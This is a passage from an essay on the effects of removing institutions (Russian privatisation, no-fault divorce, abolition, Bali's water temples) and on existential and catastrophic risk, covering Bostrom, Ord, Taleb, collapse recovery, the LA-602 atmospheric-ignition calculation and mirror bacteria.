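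In *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?*, Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski (2010) reached a similar conclusion from the same data. They accepted that social conditions can affect health, but thought the original analysis had data problems and made implausible assumptions about timing.

Stuckler, King and McKee then joined a larger team that collected new evidence for *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017). The team chose 20 Russian towns that each depended on one big enterprise. In ten of them, at least 90 percent of the enterprise's shares passed into private hands within two years. In the other ten, which closely resembled the first group in 1991, less than half did. Interviewers asked almost 14,000 people about their parents, siblings and partners. By the end of 1998, 10.6 percent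 of the men in the fast-privatising towns had died, against 9.3 percent in the slow ones. After adjusting for age, drinking, smoking and other differences, the team estimated that men in the fast-privatising towns had a 13 percent higher risk of death, with a range of 1 to 26 percent.

This is better evidence than the comparison of countries, because the towns shared a government, a currency and a history. But people were recalling relatives' drinking habits from twenty years earlier, and the bottom of the range is close to zero. The enterprises that were privatized fastest may also have been in worse shape to begin with, in ways the matching did not account for.

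Alcohol is the main rival explanation. Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller (2012), in *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis*, argue that the Soviet campaign against drinking in 1985–88 saved many heavy drinkers, who died a few years later, after it ended. Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, reply that this pattern disappears outside the Russian Far East, in regions with about 80 percent of the population. However, they chose which regions to separate partly by how much each influenced the result, and removing the most influential regions would weaken almost any finding. Their stronger reply is that Hungary had no such campaign, yet its death rate for men in their late thirties was 45 percent higher in 1994 than in 1988.

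Both sides agree that heavy drinking killed many of these men, but they disagree about why the men drank. The figure of 12.8 percent is too fragile to rely on. Rapid privatisation probably raised mortality moderately in one-company towns, though this is unproven. Even if cheap vodka caused most of the deaths, it became cheap because the state abruptly gave up its control of alcohol, so the deaths would still have followed the removal of an institution.

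### Easier divorce

Until the late 1960s, most American states granted a divorce only if one spouse proved the other was at fault, for example through adultery or cruelty. California changed its law in 1969, and most other states soon allowed one spouse to end a marriage without the other's consent. Critics warned that this would undermine the family and therefore the upbringing of children.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used the different dates of these reforms as a natural experiment in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006). They found that in states that adopted unilateral divorce, suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 percent, domestic violence by about 30 percent, and the number of women murdered by their partners by about 10 percent. They found no clear change in suicide among men. Some women escaped violence by leaving, but the law could also help those who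 stayed, because a violent husband now knew that his wife could leave.

The result for suicide is the firmest because it comes from death records covering many years. The result for violence relies on two national surveys, from 1976 and 1985, and many states had already changed their laws before the first survey.

The critics were right about some things. Divorce rates rose after the reforms, although Wolfers found in a separate study that most of the increase had disappeared within about a decade. The economist Jonathan Gruber reported in 2004 that people who had grown up under the new laws had less education and lower family incomes as adults, and were more likely to kill themselves. So the old law did give children some protection, partly by keeping parents in marriages they wanted to leave, and the reform moved some of the harm from wives to children. These losses were real, and a study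 of the spouses alone would have missed them, but they do not amount to the collapse of the family.

### The abolition of slavery

Defenders of American slavery argued that society depended on it. In 1858 Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina told the Senate that every society needs a class to do its menial work, and called that class the "mud-sill", the bottom timber that supports a house. Slaveholders predicted that without slavery the plantations would fail, the freed people would starve or turn to crime, and the races would go to war.

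Emancipation in the British Caribbean had already tested these predictions. Parliament freed about 800,000 people from 1 August 1834, but made most of them work for their former owners as largely unpaid "apprentices" until 1838. It paid the owners £20 million and the freed people nothing. Antigua's planters skipped the apprenticeship and freed everyone at once. Neither method led to the general uprising that planters had feared.

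The planters were partly right about sugar. In Jamaica, output fell by about half in the decade after emancipation, as many freed people left the estates to farm their own plots. Output held up in Barbados, where there was hardly any spare land to move to. Jamaica's plantations had therefore depended on slavery, but harm to the plantations was not the same as harm to Jamaican society, since most Jamaicans had been forced to work on them.

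In the United States, abolition freed about four million people and came through a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Southern states had started the war to protect slavery, so those deaths resulted at least as much from the effort to keep slavery as from the effort to end it. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that freed people worked between 28 and 37 percent fewer hours per person than they had under slavery, largely because women, children and the old spent less time in the fields. This was a loss for planters, but by 1880 the South was growing more cotton than it had before the war.

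Freed people bore most of the harm that followed emancipation. The historian Jim Downs has described how hunger and smallpox spread among people who had left the plantations with no land, money or doctors. Congress closed the Freedmen's Bureau, the agency meant to help them, in 1872. White Southerners used terror, debt and convict labour to restore much of the old control over freed people. Land and lasting protection would have prevented much of this suffering.

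### Why some removals did more damage than others

Removing an institution quickly does harm when people need something new and cannot build it in time. Russian towns inherited clinics and day-care centres from the enterprises but did not have the money to run them. A slower sale might at least have given them time to find some. Speed alone does not separate the harmful removals from the others, since Antigua ended slavery in a day and a divorce law takes effect on a fixed date. A wife who left a violent husband under the new law could use courts that already existed.

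Bali's officials planned to replace the temples' pest control with pesticides and resistant rice, which worked for a few seasons at a time. They had no plan for sharing out the water because none of them had noticed that the temples did that too.

Who bore the burden of the old arrangement seems to matter more than how quickly it was removed. Enslaved people and unhappily married women had been sustaining institutions that harmed them, and they gained as soon as the law let them stop. Balinese farmers both used the temples and benefited most from them. One practical check is whether people leave when they can. Enslaved people ran away whenever they could, and spouses filed for divorce, but the Balinese farmers went back to their temples. This check misses people who depend on an institution without belonging to it, such as the children of divorcing parents.

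It also matters whom governments consult. Parliament listened closely to slave owners, who predicted ruin and stood to lose a fortune. Enslaved Jamaicans had already made their opposition clear, as tens of thousands of them had joined a rebellion at the end of 1831. In Bali, the government took advice from foreign consultants, though downstream farmers could have told it that water was the problem. People who follow a practice can't always explain what it does, as with cassava, but these farmers understood their own situation well.

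These five cases are all famous, so, like the European Environment Agency's collection of ignored warnings, they can't be used to estimate how often removal does harm. They do show that some removals are much easier to reverse than others. Balinese farmers could resume coordinated planting within about ten years because the temples were still standing and people remembered how to use them. By contrast, nobody at Edward River had held a large initiation for 42 years by the time of Taylor's last visit.

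## Which risks can a society survive and learn from?

Every harm described so far left people who could study it and try something different. Balinese farmers went back to planting together, and Congress passed a stronger steamboat law after a weak one had failed. Since the 1980s, philosophers and risk researchers have tried to work out which disasters would allow no second attempt. They agree that extinction is one, but agree much less about disasters that would kill most people but not everyone.

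### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to disagree. This is because extinction also means the loss of all future generations, according to 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

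Parfit's conclusion depends on whether the survivors of the first war recover. Suppose 8 billion people are alive, another 800 billion would live after them, and the first war kills 7.92 billion. If the survivors soon rebuild, nearly all of the 800 billion still get to live, so killing the last 80 million people would cause the loss of about 800 billion lives. But if the survivors never rebuild, and only 8 billion people ever live after them, the first war has already caused the loss of about 800 billion lives, and killing the last 80 million adds only about 8 billion more.

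Some philosophers deny that never existing harms anyone. They might accept Parfit's second argument, that extinction would end the sciences, the arts and moral progress just as they were getting started. This argument also depends on the survivors of the first war resuming those activities.

### Endurable and terminal risks

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He calls a risk endurable if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them permanently, so he counts a life sentence in prison as terminal for the prisoner.

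| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | An asteroid that kills everyone |

The bottom right cell contains existential risks, which Bostrom defines as risks of wiping out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reducing its potential.

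The thinning of the ozone layer is an odd example of an endurable risk, because it might not have stayed endurable if countries had not restricted CFCs. Whether a risk is endurable can depend on whether anyone responds in time.

Bostrom argues that people learned by trial and error to handle most dangers, including epidemics, poisonous foods and industrial accidents. But with an existential risk, he writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He doubts that existing institutions are ready for this, since they grew out of experience with other kinds of disaster. Every country would also benefit from prevention whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let others pay.

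In *The Precipice* (2020), the Australian philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. EA Forum's *Civilizational collapse* notes that Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as one of the three main types. The other two are extinction and a permanent dystopia. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) calls the estimate very rough and reports his observation that humanity spends less on preventing such a catastrophe than on ice cream.

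Ord's definition is hard to apply to a collapse while it is happening. Survivors might live in much the same way for centuries whether or not the collapse was recoverable, so only later generations could tell which it had been.

### The case for making mistakes

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended trial and error against the demand that nobody should try anything new without proof that it is safe. He argued that many dangers show up only in use, so a society that waits for proof may wait forever, and it also loses whatever safety the new thing would have brought. Small mistakes teach people how to avoid large ones. In his view, a society should build up wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations, which help it recover from dangers that nobody imagined, instead of guarding against every danger it can imagine.

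The Franklin Institute learned why steamboat boilers explode by experimenting on them, and inspectors and engineers later turned such knowledge into rules. But societies can learn this way only if each mistake is small enough to survive and becomes apparent soon enough to correct. Boilers met both conditions. Leaded petrol met only the first, because almost everyone had breathed the exhaust before researchers could measure what it did to children. Extinction meets neither, and the same might be true of an irreversible trial such as the release of mirror life, microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

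Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) used probability theory to make a similar distinction in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They recommend weighing costs against benefits, and approve of tinkering, where harm stays local and past data are a good guide. They would put the burden of proof on the people proposing an action only when it might cause irreversible harm that spreads everywhere.

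Taleb and colleagues accept nuclear power in small amounts, because an accident would damage one region. They would severely limit genetically modified crops, because modified plants can breed with wild ones and spread out of control. This second judgement is much more doubtful. A plant's ability to spread worldwide does not show that it could ruin the world, and in 2016 the US National Academies reported finding no good evidence that food from these crops was less safe than other food. Taleb and colleagues would reply that evidence of ruin always comes too late. But that is true of any danger, including imaginary ones, so it cannot be enough to justify forbidding a particular crop.

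### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A gambler who loses half their money can win it back, but one who loses all of it cannot keep betting. Taleb and colleagues call such a total loss ruin, a term from insurance, and describe it as an absorbing barrier, a point of no return.

Suppose a society runs a 1 percent risk of ruin every decade. Its chance of surviving one decade is 99 percent, and its chance of surviving two is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 percent. Its chance of surviving 100 decades is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37 percent.

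| Number of decades | Chance of lasting if the risk is always 1% | If it is always 0.1% | If it starts at 1% and halves every decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 60.6% | 98.0% |

A 1 percent risk per decade seems reasonable each time someone proposes it. People who have survived ten such decades may also feel they have been too cautious, although they had about a 90 percent chance of surviving at that level of risk.

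Taleb and colleagues conclude that a society that keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined, and should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable. This is right if the risk never falls below some fixed level, but not if it keeps falling fast enough, as the last column shows. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century, humanity would have about a 16 percent chance of lasting ten centuries, which is a reason to bring the risk down and keep it down.

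Earlier gains do not make up for ruin. Suppose a technology makes a society 10 percent richer every decade but carries a 1 percent risk of ruin each time. A society that lasts 100 decades ends up almost 14,000 times richer. The average gain is about 5,000-fold even when ruined societies are counted as having nothing, so someone who considered only the average would recommend the technology. Yet in 63 cases out of 100, nobody survives. A society that lost half its wealth would regain it in less than eight decades at the same rate of growth, because it would still have the other half to build on.

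The gains can help if people use them to lower the risk itself. Only a rich society can afford telescopes to look for asteroids and rockets to deflect them. So Wildavsky's argument for growth is still relevant to risks of ruin, provided that growth reduces more risk than it creates.

Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as an infinite harm because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit could justify any chance of it. But then one chance in a trillion is as bad as one in ten, and a government has no way to choose between them. Refusing a technology, such as the rocket, can also carry some chance of ruin. Taleb and colleagues partly avoid this problem by treating natural variations as practically free of risk, since life has survived them for 3 billion years. The arithmetic in the table is a better argument because it works without infinities.

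### After the Black Death

Collapse with survivors lies between survivable setbacks and extinction. The Black Death is the usual evidence that societies can come through enormous losses. It killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and perhaps a tenth of the people in the world. According to A Happier World's video summary of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, Europe's population recovered within two centuries, and the plague did little to hold back the continent's technology or economy.

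Many survivors ended up better off. In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp explains that labour became scarce, so workers could bargain for higher wages, and that men grew taller, which usually means they were eating better. Women's average height seems to have fallen. Kemp thinks this too was a sign of better diets, because well-fed girls reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. That may be true, but the explanation is hard to disprove if it counts both taller men and shorter women as evidence of better living.

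People learned from the plague as well, though slowly and without knowing what caused it. In 1377 Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began making travellers from infected places wait a month before entering the city, and other ports developed the practice into quarantine.

Europe recovered from the Black Death with advantages that survivors of a nuclear war would lack. The plague killed people but left fields, ploughs and mills intact. Most survivors already knew how to grow food, and they did not depend on power stations or parts from another continent. A Happier World adds that no collapse in history has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, so nobody has seen what happens after a larger loss.

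### Could humanity recover from a global collapse?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez tried to estimate how likely a global collapse would be to lead to human extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and government for more than six months. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity without damaging infrastructure or the climate, and very unlikely after one that killed 90 percent and caused a nuclear winter. If 99.99 percent died, leaving 800,000 people, she thought extinction fairly unlikely.

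Her main reason is that the survivors would have time to learn. Leftover food and goods would last them a year or more, and longer if few people were left. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and as few as 100 to 1,000 survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

Rodriguez also considered evidence on the other side from Joseph Henrich, whose account of cassava appeared earlier. More than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition were stranded in the Arctic and died because they did not know how to hunt there, though the Inuit had lived in the region for many generations. City dwellers might fare no better after a collapse. But humanity would survive even if only some groups had the right knowledge.

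Rodriguez supports this with a calculation. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99 to the power 80, or 45 percent. If each group has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all die out is about 1 in 5,000. The same formula gave a high risk of ruin over 100 decades because a society has to survive every decade, but here it lowers the risk of extinction because only one group has to survive.

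The calculation assumes that the groups live or die independently. If there were a 10 percent chance of a disaster that killed them all, such as a disease that had spread everywhere, the chance of extinction would be at least 10 percent however many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers like this would raise the risk, and reports spending only about an hour on some of the questions about the worst case. Her conclusion seems sound for the first two catastrophes, where many millions of people would have to die out everywhere, and much less certain for the third.

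Surviving is easier than rebuilding an industrial society, and Rodriguez left the question of rebuilding for later work. A Happier World considers a scenario with 80 million survivors, about the world's population in 2500 BC, but with libraries, buildings and machines that they could copy. It predicts that they would industrialise again, though perhaps only after centuries. The main obstacle it identifies is that people are using up the most accessible coal, which the survivors would probably need. A small population might also fail to grow back, since birth rates do not always stay above replacement level. The Industrial Revolution happened once and spread from there, so nobody can say how likely it would be to happen again.

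Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, took up the question in a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment under the script from A Happier World, Belfield summarised the chapter's conclusion that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or be unrecoverable, but that neither outcome can be ruled out. Belfield thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Survivors might rebuild the factories under a tyranny that then persists. By Ord's definition, that could be an existential catastrophe even if the population and economy fully recovered.

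In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) is the most pessimistic of the three about a future collapse but unusually positive about past ones. Many early states taxed, conscripted and enslaved their people, who often lived better after the state collapsed. After Somalia's dictatorship collapsed in 1991, infant mortality fell by 24 percent within a decade, and most measures of welfare improved faster than in neighbouring countries. Kemp warns that much of the older evidence is uncertain. For example, when the city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, many of the missing people had probably moved to the countryside.

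If a state collapsed today, its people would have fewer ways to support themselves than people did in the past. In the interview *‘Self-termination is most likely’*, Kemp points out that people could once easily return to farming or to hunting and gathering, and that elites fought over a fallen state with swords or muskets, whereas today they have nuclear weapons. The average European now uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day in all forms, compared with 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer, and more than half of humanity lives in cities. Kemp argues that the more a state helps its citizens, and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse will be, so Denmark's would do far more harm than Somalia's did.

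It is less clear whether Kemp thinks a global collapse would be permanent. His British publisher, Penguin, warns of "a final collapse", which rules out recovery, but Penguin Random House's American page for *Goliath's Curse* describes a likely collapse as "long-lasting and more dire than ever before", which leaves recovery possible.

Rodriguez and Kemp disagree less than their tones suggest. Most people could not feed themselves without modern systems, as Kemp says, but a minority of subsistence farmers would still be tens of millions of people, as Rodriguez says. Both can be right if a collapse would kill billions without ending the species. Their main disagreement is over whether the survivors would rebuild. The history of regional collapses cannot settle this, because other societies nearby had usually kept the knowledge, seeds and tools that the survivors had lost.

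### How a survivable collapse can lead to ruin

In a series of essays in 2022, the writer Pasha Kamyshev argued that the collapse of nations is a separate danger from extinction but makes extinction more likely. A society needs competent institutions to prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, and it loses that competence as it collapses. Kamyshev thought that social media algorithms and other forms of AI were already weakening the trust these institutions depend on.

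Kamyshev personally estimated a 31 percent chance that Western civilisation would collapse by 2033, and a 92 percent chance by 2070, if AI systems kept developing without better alignment to human interests. The estimates rest partly on theories that empires decline after about 250 years. Such averages predict little, because the more than 300 states in Kemp's collection lasted 326 years on average but ranged from four years to more than a thousand. Kamyshev also counted hyperinflation as a form of collapse, though Germany recovered from it within a few years in the 1920s.

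The argument about competence holds without these dates. Suppose a stable world runs a 0.1 percent risk of ruin each decade, and a collapse raises that risk to 2 percent per decade for the next century. The chance of avoiding ruin over that century falls from 99 percent to about 82 percent, even if everyone expects to recover from the collapse itself.

Collapse could also lower some risks, since people who have lost their laboratories and power stations cannot easily engineer a virus. The worst case may be a partial collapse, in which dangerous technologies outlast the institutions that controlled them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were spread over four new countries. The United States could help pay to secure and dismantle many of them because it had not collapsed too. Manheim argues in *Systemic Existential Risk* that a certain kind of complexity makes societies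 fragile, and that this fragility can create existential risk. If so, the countries that would have to help a collapsing one might be in trouble for the same reasons.

### Survivable for whom?

Dividing risks into survivable and non-survivable can make terrible events look unimportant. Bostrom wrote that even the world wars and the Black Death were, for humanity as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life." Beard and Torres took the title of their history of existential risk studies, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, from that line. Someone who measures disasters only by their effect on the far future could conclude that money for preventing a famine would be better spent elsewhere.

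Bostrom wrote that an endurable risk can still be extremely serious, and that being endurable does not make it acceptable. His comparison is open to question because it assumes that a disaster which leaves most of humanity alive has little effect on what happens later. But the First World War helped cause the Second, during which the United States built the atomic bomb. Kemp (2023) objects to the classification, arguing that existing definitions of "existential" are not useful for assessing catastrophic risk and that it makes little sense to ask whether climate change is an existential threat. A yes-or-no question does leave out how warming might combine with war or crop failure. The distinction between existential and endurable risks is still useful for deciding when a society can wait and learn, since that depends on whether anyone will be able to act afterwards.

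The other objection is that many people die in disasters that their society survives. Bostrom's grid allows for this, because the same event can fall in different cells for different groups. He notes that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be endurable for humanity but terminal for the peoples it persecuted. Rodriguez's second case is survivable only in the sense that she thinks humanity is very unlikely to die out from it. More than seven billion people are dead in that case, which is most of the people alive today.

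Survivors may also learn the wrong lesson. During the Black Death, people in many German towns blamed Jews for the plague and murdered them. Europe recovered from the plague, but the response to Nazi radio in those towns suggests that the hatred lasted for centuries.

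## How can a society judge a danger that it cannot afford to test?

Engineers learned how boilers fail by bursting them. Nobody can learn about a danger to the whole world that way, so people have to judge it beforehand from calculations, experiments on small parts of the problem, and what happened with earlier technologies. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to make such a judgement during a war.

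### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In the summer of 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether an atomic explosion could make the air hot enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which could cause more fusion and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was alarmed enough to take a train to the Midwest to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

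Hans Bethe, another member of the group, worked through the problem and found the reaction extremely unlikely. Decades later he told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and that it never occurred to him during the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, are less sure that anyone could have ruled it out by then, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

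The fullest calculation is in LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. They compared how fast very hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. Where the three did not know a number, they assumed the worst, for instance that every fusion would release the largest possible amount of energy.

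Even so, the air always lost energy faster than it gained it. They called the ratio of loss to gain the safety factor. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. That margin is thin, but no bomb could bring the air near that temperature, since real explosions heat it to a few million degrees. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would also have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. This would take more than a million kilograms of fissile material, and the bomb would have to consume all of it, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms.

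The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but it could not rule out some more complicated kind of burning. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

Some of that support came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily such nuclei fuse. For security reasons, the government did not tell the experimenters directly why it wanted the measurements. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. Colliding a few nuclei in an accelerator was a safe way to test one part of a disaster that nobody could test as a whole, but the experiment came years after the first explosion. In 1979 two American weapons scientists examined what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and oceans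 with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they actually contain.

The odds often quoted for the disaster are unreliable. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after calculating them. Horgan gives her figure as slightly less than one in three million, while Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes it as three in one million, about nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

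Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, praises the physicists for taking seriously Teller's question of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but not for how they settled it. Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from reviewing the calculations, and the physicists had strong reasons to want the bomb. Ord suggests that one team could have made the strongest possible case against the test while another analysed the danger from scratch. Both teams could have worked inside the project, so secrecy did not prevent this. Giving up the American bomb would not have removed the danger, however, because a German bomb could also have ignited the atmosphere.

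### When the calculation may be wrong

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test. Its designers expected an explosion equal to about 5 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the other. The fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were some of the best nuclear physicists in the world, and they had spent longer on this calculation than the Berkeley group had spent on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

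Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, draw a general lesson from such mistakes. A safety calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The chance that matters also has to include the possibility that it is not:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound. P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the chance if it has a serious flaw.

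Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

| Risk according to the report | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
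| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |

Refining the report's answer from one in a billion to one in a trillion achieves almost nothing, but adding a second argument helps far more. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million (third row). Two arguments that share a mistaken assumption give much less protection. The last row shows why the problem matters mainly for very small risks.

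It is reasonable to assume that at least one in a thousand arguments fails. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if all journals scrutinized papers as closely as the leading ones do. Some of those retractions would be for misconduct rather than error, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of an American particle accelerator used about 30 steps to derive a risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong.

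An extremely small probability estimate is a poor guide to the real risk, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis is much larger. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. The analysis he published with Steven Giddings was more convincing because it included a second argument in case the first was wrong. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once, and that if it did not, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

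The formula's weak point is the risk that remains if the argument fails. Nobody has a method for estimating it, and the fourth row of the table shows how much the result depends on it. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest part to estimate. For ignition of the atmosphere, it was probably very small, because the Trinity bomb fell short of the energy needed by a factor of more than a million, while Castle Bravo's designers were wrong by a factor of three. Only a kind of reaction that nobody had thought of could have made up that difference, though the Castle Bravo error also came from overlooking a reaction.

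Critics object that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) connects the objection to "Pascal's mugging", a puzzle in which someone wins any argument by threatening a large enough disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of any way that dropping a pencil could end the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. Heating the air to millions of degrees was different because Teller could describe how it might lead to disaster.

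### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. For example, the amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. Nobody has made one, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that researchers have made mirror versions of proteins and of parts of a cell's machinery. Scientists estimate that mirror bacteria may be possible within decades. Some experts expect AI to help overcome the remaining obstacles, although current models have little data on mirror molecules.

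The synthetic biologist Kate Adamala had worked towards building a mirror cell. In December 2024, she and 37 co-authors published a warning in *Science*. They asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe.

They considered the risk unlike an ordinary laboratory hazard because many natural defences depend on the shape of molecules. A normal germ that escapes from a laboratory meets immune systems that can recognise at least some of its parts, and viruses and other microbes that attack it. An accident with smallpox would be terrible, but doctors know how to stop the disease. A mirror bacterium might evade many of the natural defences. It could then infect people, animals and plants on a scale that no ordinary germ does, and keep multiplying in soil and water, where nobody could remove it.

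The best reason for doubt is that a mirror bacterium might starve, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for it, as a left-handed glove does for a right hand. Adamala and colleagues answered that some nutrients have no handedness and that certain bacteria can already live on them. That shows a mirror bacterium could survive, but not that it would grow fast enough to compete with the trillions of well-fed microbes around it. Immune systems might also cope better than the warning suggests, since some of their defences do not depend on recognising a particular shape.

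Others may worry that a ban would spread to useful research. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The scientists who issued the warning wanted that work to continue, and a single molecule cannot reproduce. The line between useful and dangerous research is less clear for mirror versions of the machinery that builds proteins, which could produce medicines but would also bring scientists closer to making a whole mirror cell.

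Mirror life has no equivalent of LA-602. The physicists needed a handful of quantities and knew the laws that connected them, but nobody can calculate how a new organism would fare in every soil, sea and body on Earth. This makes the flawed-argument formula hard to apply. The formula would also lower the estimate if a report said that disaster was practically certain, because that report could be flawed too. As with nitrogen, researchers can study parts of the question safely, such as how immune systems react to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

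The case for waiting is stronger than it was in 1942 because delay would sacrifice so little. In 1942 the Americans feared that Germany would build the bomb first. No country is known to depend on having mirror bacteria, and most of the expected benefits come from molecules, not organisms. Changing course is also still easy because companies and careers do not yet depend on the technology, though Collingridge thought people usually know too little to act at this stage. However, the moratorium of 2024 was a request from scientists. Unless governments make it binding, it works only while everyone able to build such an organism respects it.

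### Does past survival show that the next technology is safe?

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented so far, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it will survive the next one. Suppose 20 of those technologies might have been disastrous. If each had carried a 14 percent chance of ruin, humanity would still have had a 5 percent chance of surviving all 20. The record makes risks above 14 percent hard to believe, but it cannot show that the risk is as low as one in a thousand. It is also weak evidence about a new technology that works quite differently from the others.

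Survivorship bias could weaken the evidence further. Someone who studies only companies that still exist will underestimate how often companies fail. Similarly, people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. Suppose two possible universes each have a million inhabited planets. Every planet survives in the safe universe, but only 1,000 survive in the dangerous one. In either universe, people on a surviving planet look back on an unbroken record of survival. Some philosophers and physicists conclude that these people cannot infer from their survival which universe they live in.

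Critics reply with a story by the philosopher John Leslie, in which a firing squad of fifty marksmen all miss their prisoner. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that survival is evidence of safety for a similar reason. In the example, anyone who first thought the two universes equally likely should now favour the safe one by 1,000 to 1. The two sides disagree about whether the fact to explain is that *somebody* survived, which is true in both universes, or that *this* planet did, which is much more surprising in the dangerous one.

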